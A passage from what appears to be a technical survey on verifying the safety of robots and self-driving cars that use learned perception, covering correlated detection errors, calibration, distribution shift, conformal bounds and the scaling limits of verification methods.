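The gap is even larger for the car in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025). Its tracker, the software that links detections of the same object from one image to the next, loses a stopped car after nine misses in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. If each image has an independent 0.1 chance of a miss, the chance of misses in all 14 given images is one in 100 trillion. If something blocked the camera for the whole of one approach in a million, the real risk would be 100 million times higher.

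Research on trackers provides indirect measurements. *Tracking the Trackers* (2017) found that as many as 18% of object paths through the recordings contained no detection at all. A detector that missed an object in half of all images, independently at random, would miss it in 20 successive images about once in a million times. Some of the undetected objects were probably small or hidden behind others, and newer detectors should miss fewer. More images would not have helped with any object that stayed hidden.

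*Animal Detection in Man-made Environments* (2019) describes an attempt to recover missed detections by tracking each animal through the frames in which the detector failed to find it. The researchers had chosen this detector partly because its poor performance left plenty of room for improvement. Tracking barely raised the share of animals found, because the detector seldom found an animal in one frame and then missed it in several later ones. Most of its misses therefore seem to have come in sequences where it never found the animal.

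*Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) builds the dependence between misses into a tracker. Each object has a hidden property, "detectable" or "not detectable", which tends to persist from one time step to the next. In one recording, the detector missed a car for three steps, probably because the car was far away and its black surface absorbed laser light. If a tracker had been 99.9% sure of the car beforehand and assumed independent misses at a rate of 5%, it would then put the probability that the car existed at 0.11. With the hidden property, the probability would be 0.875. The car was still there, and a planner that relied on the 0.11 figure might have driven as if the road were empty.

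These two figures rest on illustrative settings. In tests on recordings of 281 vehicles, the hidden property raised a standard tracking score only slightly, from 73.4 to 74.7 with a simple detector and from 86.4 to 86.6 with a strong one. Motro and Ghosh suggest that the gain with the strong detector was so small because their tracker already estimated which objects were hidden behind others, so few unexplained misses may have remained. This suggests that including one common cause in the state can remove much of the dependence. Allowing false detections to persist made a much bigger difference, raising the scores from 60.6 to 74.7 and from 81.4 to 86.6.

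### Short gaps and long ones

A good tracker can fill in a short gap, so the length of a run of misses may matter more than the average miss rate. In *Beyond Leaderboard Scores*, Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados (2026) gave seven trackers the same detections from recordings made by a robot moving among pedestrians. After one second without a detection, the best tracker still had the right person in the right place in 45.4% of cases, the second best in 37.0%, and each of the other five in less than 1%. A version given the pedestrians' true identities and movements reached 86.8%, so better trackers could bridge more of these gaps.

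*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) used a Markov chain with two states, detected and not detected, to decide when a self-driving car in a simulator lost sight of the vehicle ahead. The study varied the detection rate and the length of the gaps in detection separately. Collisions became rarer as the detection rate rose to about 75%, but further increases made no difference. The length of the gaps had a much stronger effect, and the car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if every gap was short.

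In another test, a pedestrian crossed the road. The simulated system detected the pedestrian in every image but sometimes failed to link the new detection to the earlier ones. It then treated the pedestrian as a new object and restarted its speed estimate. As the chance of losing track approached 50% per image, the car could no longer predict the pedestrian's path and didn't brake. Frequent, brief errors did little harm when the car was following another car, but losing track of a pedestrian was dangerous even with perfect detection. This is a strong argument for analysing the closed loop instead of the detector alone.

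*The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for driverless cars, calls for engineers to state the formula they use to get from the error rate for single images to the probability of a dangerous sequence of errors. The formula can differ between conditions because rain, for example, may cause a series of errors in locating an oncoming car. Engineers who multiply the single-image rates should have to justify doing so for each condition.

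### One error rate for light and dark

Lighting affects many images in a row, as fog does. In the tests by Watson and colleagues, TaxiNet's accuracy on heading fell from 91% in bright images to 54% in dark ones, and its errors in the dark were mostly in one direction. When the aircraft was on the centre line, pointing straight ahead, and the network got its position right, it classified the heading as "left" in 621 of 1,134 dark images and 44 of 1,038 bright ones.

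Watson and colleagues therefore built one confusion matrix for each kind of light and computed the probability of failure over two stretches of 20 steps each. For comparison, they built a pooled model from all the images. Each column of the table is for a different starting position, where the aircraft is with a probability of at least 90%. The calculation assigns the remaining probability to the starting positions that make failure most likely.

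| Light in the two stretches | On the centre line, pointing straight | Near the centre | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 0.030 | 0.099 | 0.215 |
| Bright, dark | 0.323 | 0.371 | 0.452 |
| Dark, bright | 0.368 | 0.570 | 0.455 |
| Dark, dark | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.613 |
| Pooled, pooled | 0.307 | 0.462 | 0.399 |

From the good starting position, the pooled figure is ten times the figure for a bright trip and little more than half the figure for a dark one. It describes an aircraft whose lighting is drawn afresh at every step, so dusk can change to noon and back within a few images. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) also models the environment at each time step as a draw from one distribution. If those draws are independent, fog in the model can likewise lift or return from one image to the next.

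The pooled figure is a reasonable estimate of the average risk over trips. TaxiNet's accuracies imply that about 43% of the images were bright. If 43% of trips were bright throughout and the rest dark throughout, the average probability of failure would be at most 0.43 × 0.030 + 0.57 × 0.551 = 0.33, close to the pooled 0.307. In the fog example, averaging understated the risk fiftyfold because a collision required every look to fail. How much averaging distorts the risk therefore depends on how the errors combine, which an engineer can't tell from the accuracy figures.

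A dark stretch followed by a bright one is slightly worse than the reverse, probably because an aircraft that survives the dark stretch is often off to one side by the end of it. Even in bright light, starting on the far right raises the probability of failure from 0.030 to 0.215.

### A bound for any order of light and dark

Nobody can predict every cloud, so Watson and colleagues also prove a bound for stretches that come in an unknown order:

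1. Choose a condition φ on where the aircraft is likely to be at the start of a stretch.
2. Check that an aircraft that meets φ fails with probability at most ε during a bright stretch, and also during a dark one.
3. Check that an aircraft that gets through either kind of stretch meets φ again at the end.
4. The aircraft then survives each stretch with probability at least 1 − ε, so over k stretches it fails with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

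Unlike with the foggy looks, we can multiply the probabilities here, because Step 3 ensures that the same limit applies to every new stretch, whatever the light was before.

For TaxiNet, the check succeeds with ε = 0.306, so the bound is 31% for one stretch, 84% for five and 97% for ten. The bound is sound but loose because it uses the same risk for bright and dark stretches. An operator would gain far more by ruling out darkness than by finding a better proof. If the aircraft starts in a good enough position and meets only bright stretches, the same kind of rule works with ε = 0.01, which gives a bound of 9.6% for ten stretches.

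Watson and colleagues applied the same method to a simplified model of the small racing car, with left turns, right turns and straights in place of light and dark. From a good starting position, the car failed with probability 0.069 on four right turns and 0.338 on four left turns, and never failed on four straights. On a right turn, two straights and a left turn, it failed with probability 0.514, higher than on four left turns. The earlier segments presumably left the car badly placed for the left turn, since starting on the right-hand side raised the failure probability on four left turns to 0.804.

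If all three kinds of segment can occur, the general rule requires ε = 0.74 for the racing car, so its upper bound on the chance of failure is 93% after two segments. Without left turns, ε falls to 0.13 and the bound after four segments is 43%, about six times the 6.9% calculated directly for four right turns. With straights alone, ε is 0, so the modelled car never fails.

Watson and colleagues warn against taking the high probabilities literally, because both models greatly simplify the real systems. The models also treat errors within each light or dark stretch as independent. Separating light from dark accounts for runs of errors caused by darkness, but not for runs caused by a dirty lens or a confusing patch of paint.

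### One probability for ten metres of road

A model can also hide differences in performance within a single state. Cleaveland and colleagues show this with the emergency-braking car. In their first experiment, a weighted coin flip replaces the network, so that the true detection probability at distance d is known exactly:

p(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.1(d − 35))).

This gives 0.38 at 40 metres and 0.62 at 30. An engineer who treats that ten-metre stretch as one state will measure an average of about 0.5. With enough data, the confidence interval might run from 0.48 to 0.52, which contains the average but not the value at either end of the stretch. More data would only make the interval narrower.

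The method of Cleaveland and colleagues therefore widens the interval:

1. Divide the distances into bins and compute a confidence interval for the detection probability in each, with a union bound across the bins.
2. Fit one smooth S-shaped curve to the whole data set, by logistic regression.
3. In each bin, subtract the curve's lowest value from its highest. Extend the confidence interval by that amount in both directions.

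In the example, the curve varies by 0.245 between 30 and 40 metres, so the interval grows to 0.235–0.765. Between 34 and 36 metres the curve varies by only 0.05, but a bin that narrow contains about a fifth as much data, so its confidence interval starts out wider. The engineer has to choose a bin width that balances the variation in the curve against the amount of data.

The second experiment used YOLO11, a widely used object detector, in the driving simulator CARLA. The data came from 500 drives towards a parked car at a constant 6 metres per second, which produced 181,000 images with known distances. The braking system then controlled the approaching car in 500 further runs, each starting 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 of them, so the true chance of a collision is between 0.62 and 0.70 with 95% confidence.

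This crash rate is terrible for a braking system, but the controller is deliberately simple. It brakes only while the network detects something in the current image, so it releases the brakes whenever the network misses. The experiment is meant to test the calculation, and frequent crashes help because 500 runs are then enough to measure their probability well.

The researchers compared the measured result with the range of probabilities from each model:

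| Model of perception | Did its range contain the true probability? |
|---|---|
| Measured detection rates, treated as exact | Never |
| Confidence intervals only | Only with small bins |
| Intervals from the fitted curve alone | Not with small bins |
| Confidence intervals, widened | At every bin width |

The third row shows why the fitted curve can't simply replace the bins. The curve worked almost perfectly in the coin-flip experiment, where the true probabilities followed exactly that kind of curve. YOLO11's probabilities didn't follow one, and the curve's confidence interval covers only uncertainty about which such curve fits best.

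The result is good evidence against treating measured rates as exact, but weaker evidence that the full method will work elsewhere. The tests of different bin widths all used the same data and the same 500 crash tests, with one obstacle and one starting position, so they count as one success. A range can also contain the true value simply because it is wide. Cleaveland and colleagues describe their ranges as quite conservative for large bins, and in the coin-flip experiment 70% of the widening was already enough.

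### What the braking proof still assumes

Cleaveland and colleagues prove that their range contains the true probability with a chosen confidence, but the proof assumes that the fitted curve varies at least as much as the true detection probability in every bin. If reflections from the obstacle made the network fail between 31 and 32 metres, a smooth curve would miss the drop in detection probability, and the range might not be widened enough. The researchers report that the assumption largely held in their experiments and leave a theoretical analysis of it to future work.

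The confidence intervals also treat the images as independent, although all 181,000 came from only 500 drives. Each drive produced an image about every 60 centimetres, so it contributed eight or nine very similar images to each five-metre bin, or some 4,300 across all drives. For a detection probability around 0.5, that many independent images would give a margin of error of 1.5 percentage points. If detection succeeded or failed together on all of a drive's images in the bin, there would be only 500 independent results and the margin would be 4.4 points.

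The computed collision risk relies on the same assumption, because the model draws a new detection at every step with a probability that depends only on the car's state. The computed range still contained the measured result, so in this simulator either the dependence between detections was weak or the widening was large enough to make up for it. A test with fog on some of the drives would help show which.

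Splitting the road into finer bins doesn't help if the model leaves out the kind of error that matters. In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) fitted a detection chain to each zone around a car, using 1,000 recordings of real traffic, and added random errors in the reported position. They simulated a pedestrian stepping into the road, 500 times for each set of sensors. The camera-only car detected the pedestrian about as often as the lidar-only car. Yet the camera-only car came within a metre of the pedestrian in 99.2% of runs and the lidar-only car in none, because the camera placed the pedestrian so inaccurately that the car didn't predict a collision. A model with only two outputs, "obstacle" and "no obstacle", would have made the two cars look about equally safe.

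### Can the network report its own risk?

Many networks attach a confidence score to each output. An engineer might want to use these scores in place of measured error rates, because the scores can change from image to image as conditions change. The scores would have to be calibrated, meaning that 90% of outputs with a score of 0.9 are correct, 60% of outputs with a score of 0.6 are correct, and so on.

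The usual summary is the expected calibration error. The engineer sorts N test outputs into groups with similar scores, compares the average score in each group with the share of correct outputs, and averages the differences:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share correct_b − average score_b|,

where n_b is the number of outputs in group b. If a network is overconfident, engineers often correct it by temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a single number before converting them to probabilities. They choose the number that makes the scores fit a separate set of labelled images best.

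A model's scores can have a low calibration error overall and still be badly calibrated in a particular condition. TaxiNet's heading output was right in 70% of all images, so a score of 0.7 for every image would be perfectly calibrated over the whole set, with an ECE of zero. But that score would be 21 percentage points too low in bright light and 16 points too high in the dark. Temperature scaling applies the same correction to every image, so it generally can't fix errors in opposite directions.

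Errors in rare conditions are even easier to miss. Suppose a network gives every output a score of 0.95. It is right in 95.5% of ordinary images and in half of the images with low sun, which make up 1% of the total. Overall it is right about 95.05% of the time, so the ECE is about 0.0005, even though the network is wrong half the time in low sun, when a driver would slow down. Grouping the images by condition before averaging prevents calibration errors in different conditions from cancelling out, but an average calibration error of 0.01 could still include an error of 1 in a condition that covers 1% of images.

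The engineer can measure calibration separately in low sun if there are enough images. Checking an accuracy of 95% to within two percentage points takes about 460 independent images. If low sun appears in 1% of a random collection, the engineer would have to label about 46,000 images to find that many, so filming at sunset takes less work.

An average over all detections also gives equal weight to errors with very different consequences. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) scored errors in two large driving datasets by how hard a car would have to brake or swerve because of them, or how much speed it would lose. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds they chose for a critical error. A detector's calibration could therefore improve overall while getting worse for the critical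 minority. Kaul and colleagues offer their measures as a way to find errors worth studying, not as a substitute for closed-loop testing.

Confidence scores can still improve a controller, as they did in the DeepDECS tests. But DeepDECS used the score only to sort the cases, and took the probabilities in its model from measured error rates.

Even a score that is calibrated in every condition applies to one image at a time. Motro and Ghosh describe a detector that repeatedly reported a vehicle beside the road, with a score of about 0.15, where there was a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles. In their simplified calculation, a tracker that treats false detections as independent combines four such reports into a probability of 0.998 that the vehicle exists. The individual scores were reasonably low, but the tracker's result is wrong because it treats repeated reports of the same objects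 as separate evidence.

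## Do the guarantees survive a change of environment?

A bound computed from data applies only if the robot operates in the same conditions in which engineers gathered the data. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a survey of assumptions in this field, distinguishes abstract guarantees, which concern a model and a dataset, from operational guarantees, which concern the real robot in its surroundings. Data-based methods usually link the two by assuming that there is no distribution shift.

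Distribution shift has two causes. The environment may differ from the one in the data, for example because snow has fallen or the robot is in a new city. The robot's own controller may also lead it into states that the data rarely covered, even if the environment hasn't changed.

### How a 95% bound loses coverage

Suppose a robot's position errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. With plenty of past errors, the 95% conformal bound comes out at 19.6 centimetres. The table shows how many new errors stay within that bound if the errors then change:

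| Change after the engineer sets the bound | Errors within 19.6 cm |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| Standard deviation grows to 15 cm | 81% |
| Standard deviation grows to 20 cm | 67% |
| Every estimate moves 10 cm to the left | 83% |
| Every estimate moves 20 cm to the left | 48% |

Collecting more data from the old environment would only make the estimate of the 95% bound, 19.6 centimetres, more precise. But an engineer who knows a limit on the shift can correct for it. If no error grows by more than 10 centimetres, a bound of 29.6 centimetres still covers at least 95% of errors. If at most 3% of cases change, however much they change, the old 98% bound of 23.3 centimetres still covers at least 95%. Robust conformal prediction makes corrections of this kind, but it requires a limit on the shift, which can't be worked out from the old data.

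### When the robot causes the shift

A new controller can raise a network's error rate even if the network and the corridor stay the same. Suppose the network's errors exceed their bound in 3% of images taken in the middle of the corridor and 43% of images taken near the walls (invented numbers). If the recorded runs spent 5% of their time near the walls, the overall rate is 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 43% = 5%. A new controller that takes corners more tightly and spends 30% of its time near the walls raises the rate to 15%. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) calls this closed-loop distribution shift and notes that several earlier guarantees for learned perception ignore it. Separate error rates for each place, like those in the interval shield, avoid the problem as long as every place has enough data.

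That remedy doesn't help when people react to the robot. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call this problem endogenous distribution shift. An engineer records how pedestrians move around a robot, computes a safety margin from the errors in predicting their paths, and makes the robot keep that margin. This changes how the robot drives and therefore how the pedestrians walk, so the margin no longer fits their behaviour. Binny and Dixit repeat the recording and calculation until the margin stops changing. They prove that it settles if each change in the pedestrians' behaviour leads to a smaller change in the next round.

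The cycle gives no guarantee before it has settled, and it may never settle. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, therefore add an allowance at every round. They assume a limit, κ, on how far the other agents' paths can move for each metre by which the robot changes its margin. The new margin r then has to satisfy

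r ≥ measured bound + κ × |r − old margin|.

In one simulation, a quadcopter flies among five others and starts with a margin of 8 metres, which is assumed to be safe. The first flights give a measured bound of 1.31 metres. With κ = 0.6, the smallest allowed margin is 3.82 metres, because 1.31 + 0.6 × (8 − 3.82) = 3.82. The margin falls to about 1 metre by the fifth round, and the other quadcopters' paths stay within the margin in more than the required 90% of flights.

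This was an easy test, since the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions and no version of the method led to a collision. The proof that the margin converges doesn't cover this case, because it requires κ to be below 1/3. In the other simulation, a car passes a pedestrian who moves away from it. Margins fixed at about 0.54 metres contained the pedestrian's path in almost none of the runs, against a target of 90%, while the corrected margin settled at about 0.78 metres and met the target. A path outside the margin is not a collision, especially when the pedestrian is backing away, but the 90% guarantee no longer held for the fixed margins.

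### A shift in a Markov model

Markov models go wrong in the same way when the confusion matrix is out of date. Fan and Lin modelled a robot that either waits or drives on when it meets another robot. Its network recognised 200 of 210 collision courses in the original tests, but only 100 of 1,300 in their example of a shift. The probability of a safe move that PRISM calculates then falls from 93.51% to 78.78%.

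Even the lower figure may be too high, because a change of environment can affect how often the robot is on a collision course as well as how accurately the network detects one. Fan and Lin updated the network's error rates but left the chance of a collision course at 25%, although 52% of the new cases were collision courses. Using 52% in the equation for this robot gives a probability of about 58%.

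In a simulation of about 150,000 moves, a robot using a network trained on a tiny part of the input space moved safely 78.6% of the time, compared with 81.2% when random guesses replaced the network. Guessing was safer because it made the robot wait more often, and each move took about a fifth longer. A repair process raised the share of safe moves to 90.5%. Every 1,250 steps, it checks the network's accuracy on the last 1,000 cases, and if accuracy is below 90%, it retrains the network and computes a new controller. The improvement is an average over the whole simulation, and the robot still relies on the old network between a change in the environment and the next successful repair.

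### Testing whether the old intervals still fit

An engineer who moves a robot to a new place would like to know whether the old guarantee still applies there. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, a 2025 study by Peper, Miao, Mitra and Ruchkin, describes a method that computes the guarantee and then tests it against new data:

1. Divide the robot's states into tiles. In each tile, count how often perception gives each possible estimate, and compute a confidence interval for each probability. Together with the known controller and dynamics, these form an interval MDP.
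2. Use a model checker to find the lowest probability of success that the intervals allow.
3. Collect data in the new environment. In each tile, start from a uniform prior over the estimate probabilities and update it with the new counts. The tile's score is the posterior probability that the new environment's true rates lie inside the old intervals.

If all the new rates lie inside the old intervals, the model checker has already covered the new environment, so the old guarantee still applies.

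For the detector that missed 10 of 100 images, the interval runs from 0.049 to 0.176. If it misses 12 of 100 images in a new town, the score is about 0.92, and if it misses 30, the score is about 0.001. But if it misses only one, the score is also low, about 0.04, even though the new town is safer than the old one. A low score therefore means that the environment has changed, but not necessarily for the worse.

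Peper and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that has to reach a waypoint without hitting two barriers just beyond it. The robot knows its own position but has only noisy estimates of the waypoint's. They divided the area into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each. To create a shift, they added a constant offset to the estimates, and they ran the robot 1,000 times in each environment:

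| Offset | Runs that succeeded | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (four datasets) | 100% | 0.65–0.78 |
| 2.45 | 50.5% | 0.0000 |
| 2.60 | 26.3% | 0.0000 |
| 3.00 | 2.5% | 0.0000 |

All ten shifted environments scored 0.0000, so the score separated them perfectly from the original one.

However, the study leaves out every offset between 0 and 2.45 because Peper and colleagues couldn't label them conclusively. They counted an environment as shifted only if its measured success rate was clearly below PRISM's range for the probability of success, which was 0.58 to 1. An engineer most needs the test for the excluded environments. When half of the runs fail, counting the failures in the same 1,000 runs is enough to reveal the problem. The score would be more useful where perception errors are common enough to count but failures are not, and the experiment doesn't cover that case.

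The reported scores are also medians over the tiles, whereas the theorem requires the new environment to fit the intervals in every tile. Peper and colleagues chose the median because tiles with little data get very low scores and would determine the minimum. If ten independent tiles each had a score of 0.7, the chance that all ten fit would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, and this model has 576 tiles. A shift that affects only the tiles beside the barriers, where errors matter most, would hardly change the median. The scores of 0.65 to 0.78 are useful measures of similarity, but they aren't confidence levels for the theorem's guarantee.

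The score also depends on how the engineer sets up the model. Wider intervals make a new environment more likely to fit but lower the guaranteed probability of success. In a separate comparison of tile sizes, apparently without any shift, the scores were between 0.31 and 0.46, so all of them would have failed the threshold of 0.5 that Peper and colleagues suggest as reasonable.

The shift test used no camera, but Peper and colleagues applied the first two steps to the Mountain Car task using noisy images. They proved a success probability of at least 0.9991 from two starting points. In both, the car is close to the goal and already moving towards it at or near top speed, so it needs only three or four more time steps. They computed scores for this task only at the original level of image noise.

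### Indexing the environment by something observable

An engineer who knows more about the form of a shift can use a smaller correction. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume in *When Environments Shift* that the behaviour of other road users depends on a quantity the robot can observe, such as traffic density. They train a diffusion model, a type of generative network, to produce typical prediction errors for each value of that quantity. While driving, the robot measures the quantity, generates 500 to 1,000 errors for that value and computes a conformal bound from them. It then widens the bound to allow for the difference between generated and real errors.

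In the tests, a simulated car shares a two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles, and the observable quantity is the obstacles' average sideways speed. The ten environments differ in where the obstacles are heading, and the diffusion model was trained on five of them. With the allowance, the bounds met their 90% target in all ten environments, and there were almost no collisions. Without the allowance, or with a single bound from the original environment, a car that planned its whole route at the start had more safety violations. Replanning at every step prevented many collisions even where the bounds had failed.

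Four of the five unseen environments lay between two the model had trained on, so this was mostly a test of interpolation. If rain made the obstacles brake later without changing their sideways speed, the model would generate the wrong errors. Only a large enough allowance would cover the difference, and Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know the size of the shift without prior knowledge. They estimate it from a few recordings in the new environment or, if there are none, from the most similar known environments. They leave shifts caused by the robot itself to future work.

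### Adjusting the bound while driving

Adaptive conformal prediction makes no assumption about how the environment changes. If the target is for 5% of errors to exceed the bound, the method might raise the bound by 19 millimetres after each error that exceeds it and lower it by 1 millimetre after each error that doesn't. The increases and decreases balance only if one error in 20 exceeds the bound, so in the long run about 5% do, whatever the change.

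But all 50 excess errors in 1,000 steps could occur in one bank of fog. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes this point about AdaptNC, a recent method whose guarantee covers only the long-run average. The robot also has to find out how large each error was. It can check a pedestrian's predicted path by watching where the pedestrian goes, but it has no such check when its camera misjudges a distance. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) notes that earlier guarantees for unfamiliar images require either new labels during operation or a known limit on the shift. Its own method needs neither, but the evidence for that method's safety is only empirical.

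Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, adjust a robot's safety margin to the people around it. Conformal risk control limits the average size of a loss, here the amount by which an error exceeds the margin, instead of how often errors exceed it. The target was 99% safety. The table shows the share of simulated runs with each outcome; the crowd's movements came from a model trained on recordings of real pedestrians:

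| Setting and margin | Collision | Safety rule broken | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, no margin | 16% | 57% | 100% |
| One person, fixed margin | 0% | 1% | 14% |
| One person, adjusted margin | 2% | 15% | 78% |
| Crowd, no margin | 38.8% | 81.4% | 96.4% |
| Crowd, fixed margin | 10.2% | 49.0% | 31.6% |
| Crowd, adjusted margin | 3.0% | 53.2% | 84.8% |

The adjusted margin is a good compromise between safety and progress, but it missed its target. Gonzales and colleagues attribute this to errors made by the network that chooses the margin. Their theorem also requires an extra margin that doesn't appear in the published algorithm. The guarantee covers only a single step of a tenth of a second, so even if it held exactly, a run of 80 independent steps would have a 55% chance of breaking the rule at least once.

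The method assumes that conditions change gradually. Its bound includes a term for the difference between old and new data, which Gonzales and colleagues describe as difficult to compute but probably small. The margin changes during operation, but the network that sets it was trained beforehand and doesn't learn from new errors, so they expect the method to perform worse under distribution shift.

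### Safety filters that track a belief

A robot that prepares for everything a person might do is often unable to move. A belief-space safety filter keeps a probability for each explanation of the person's behaviour and prepares only for the worst action under any explanation that is still plausible. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) tests one on a simulated car that meets somebody crossing the road. The car has to infer whether this is a pedestrian or a faster Segway rider, and which of nine places they are heading for. The simulated person has learned to cause collisions, partly by moving in ways that keep the car uncertain.

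In 1,000 trials, the car stayed safe in 94.3% and completed its task in 99.8%. With a filter that ignored beliefs, those rates were 77.7% and 37.6%. Both filters are neural networks that approximate the ideal one, because the belief version has 18 state variables and exact calculation is impractical beyond about seven. Hu therefore certifies the filter by testing it. Of 20,000 runs, 438 were unsafe, which supports a safety level of 97.34% at a confidence of 99.999%.

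In 338 of the unsafe runs, the person had done something the car's beliefs had ruled out. Hu trained a classifier to recognise starting situations where this is likely and repeated the test without those situations. Only 107 of 20,000 runs were unsafe, which raises the certified level to 99.21%. But the classifier rejects 4.67% of starting situations, and in those the car has to hand control to a human driver or a more cautious filter. If these fallbacks always failed, the level across all starting situations would be about 94.6%.

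The certificate assumes that the person follows the same policy as in the tests and that using the filter doesn't change the distribution of encounters. It doesn't limit how far either can shift. Hu argues instead that a hostile opponent is a hard test, so the car should fail no more often with ordinary people than with that opponent. That is plausible, but people can surprise a robot unintentionally, and an opponent trained to exploit some weaknesses may not expose others.

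### Proofs that need no frequencies

Advocates of worst-case proof can reply that most of these difficulties come from relying on frequencies. The robot that steers towards the middle of its lane stays within 2 metres of it if its position estimate is never wrong by more than 2 metres, however often fog covers the road. A reachability proof also covers the states the controller leads the robot into, because it computes them instead of sampling them. If the controller changes, the engineer has to run the proof again, but needs new recordings only if the assumed limits came from runs with the old controller.

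But a shift can also take the robot outside the assumed set. If snow causes an error of 3 metres, the lane proof no longer applies, just as the racing car's proof stopped applying when its laser beams hit reflective walls. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) contrasts the two kinds of guarantee. A verifier's guarantee is exact within its stated domain and a statistical guarantee is approximate, but both need checking again if the domain changes. For a camera, the limit on the error usually comes from test images, so a proof that assumes this limit depends on the test data as much as a Markov model does. The proof for the taxiing aircraft, for example, assumed limits that covered up to 99.68% of the errors in a test set.

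Worst-case assumptions can still be easier to monitor. A single wind gauge reading shows that the wind has exceeded its assumed limit, whereas reliably detecting a rise in an error rate from 5% to 10% takes 150 to 200 independent labelled cases. This advantage largely disappears for perception errors, because the robot can't measure them without knowing its true position. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) concludes that neither tests nor proofs before deployment can rule out unexpected conditions, and recommends adding a runtime monitor and a verified backup controller.

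### What would settle it

The most direct evidence comes from running the finished system where it will work. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) samples starting points from the deployment conditions, runs the complete controller from each and uses the number of failures to bound the probability of failure. These runs include any shift that the controller itself causes, but they can't show whether the guarantee would hold after a later change in the environment, such as the onset of winter.

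To test whether a guarantee survives a change of environment, engineers would have to set the guarantee first and then change the environment in small steps, including the moderate shifts that Peper and colleagues left out. A calibration check requires 460 independent runs, so ten levels of shift would need about 4,600. That is practical in a simulator and possible with a small robot and a real camera. At each level, the engineers would compare the guaranteed probability with the measured one and record whether the method gave a warning before the guarantee failed. They would then repeat the test with a different controller.

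To judge robust conformal prediction, engineers would most need to know how often the real shift exceeded the estimated limit in environments unlike any in the training data. For worst-case proof, they would most need to know how often measured errors fell outside the assumed set. They could get both figures from the same recordings if something other than the robot's own perception measured its true position.

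## Do the methods reach the robots now being built?

Most of the systems analysed so far are small. The braking car and the taxiing aircraft each have two state variables, and their networks output little more than "obstacle" or a position. Many newer robots run on a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Manganaris and colleagues are alarmed that the complexity making such robots useful also seems to limit how much confidence anyone can have in them.

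### Twenty cells per variable

Dividing each of d state variables into k cells gives a Markov model kᵈ states, because every new variable splits each existing cell into k. The model also needs transitions. If one step can take the robot to any of five values of each variable, every cell has 5ᵈ possible successors. For k = 20, that makes 20ᵈ × 5ᵈ = 100ᵈ transitions:

| Robot | Variables | Cells | Transitions |
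|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a hill (position and speed) | 2 | 400 | 10,000 |
| Drone treated as a point (position and velocity in three directions) | 6 | 64 million | 1 trillion |
| Drone that also tilts and turns | 12 | 4.1 × 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ |

The Mountain Car model that Peper and colleagues checked has about 1,000 cells and 23,000 transitions, which puts it near the top of this table. At eight bytes per transition, the six-variable model would take up 8 terabytes, and no computer could store the twelve-variable one.

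The amount of data needed also grows. Peper and colleagues collected 200 estimates in each tile of their waypoint model. At that rate, 64 million cells would require 12.8 billion labelled estimates. Engineers can leave out cells the robot never reaches and use larger cells where precision matters less, but each added variable still multiplies the number of cells that remain. The Bluetooth study could include more than 10¹⁰ states because its model had a repeating structure, and a robot among irregular obstacles offers less repetition.

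### Reachable sets without a grid

Worst-case tools can avoid the grid. With d variables, the nearly linear Taylor models that Shen and Chou use need roughly d² numbers per time step. For 72 variables that is about 5,000, whereas a grid with 20 cells per variable would have more than 10⁹³ cells.

The 72-variable system is a simulated swarm of six quadrotors linked by spring-like forces. Computing its reachable sets over two seconds of flight took 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds for a single quadrotor. In the position variables, the computed sets were on average 1.37 times the size of sets estimated from 100,000 sampled runs. Samples can miss extreme cases, so the computed sets probably exceed the true ones by less than this.

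An arm with ten joints and 40 state variables was harder. The computed region for its hand had 3.4 times the area of the sampled one, and still 2.2 times after the tool had split the starting set into 512 pieces. Longer periods were a bigger problem. When Shen and Chou made the flights of a quadrotor with a neural controller five times as long, the bounds became infinite for 42% of the trajectories, or 24% with splitting. So the number of variables matters less than it does in grid-based methods, but the proofs cover short periods, and none of these systems uses a camera.

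### Why undecided neurons slow a proof

A large network can be easier to verify than a small one, because branch and bound splits the problem only at undecided neurons, whose input could be either negative or positive. If m neurons are undecided, there can be up to 2ᵐ cases. A network with a million neurons, 20 of them undecided, therefore has at most about a million cases, while a network with 300 neurons, 100 of them undecided, has up to about 10³⁰.

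Camera images tend to leave many neurons undecided. Suppose a neuron adds up n inputs, each about 1 in size and multiplied by 1/√n with a random sign. The total is typically about 1 in size, whatever n is. If every input can vary by 0.01 in either direction, the total can vary by n × 0.01/√n = 0.01√n in either direction. This is 0.02 for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, so few neurons can change sign, but 9.6 for the 921,600 numbers of a modest colour image, so almost every neuron can. Image networks reduce this effect by connecting each early neuron to a small patch of the picture, but the ranges can widen again from layer to layer.

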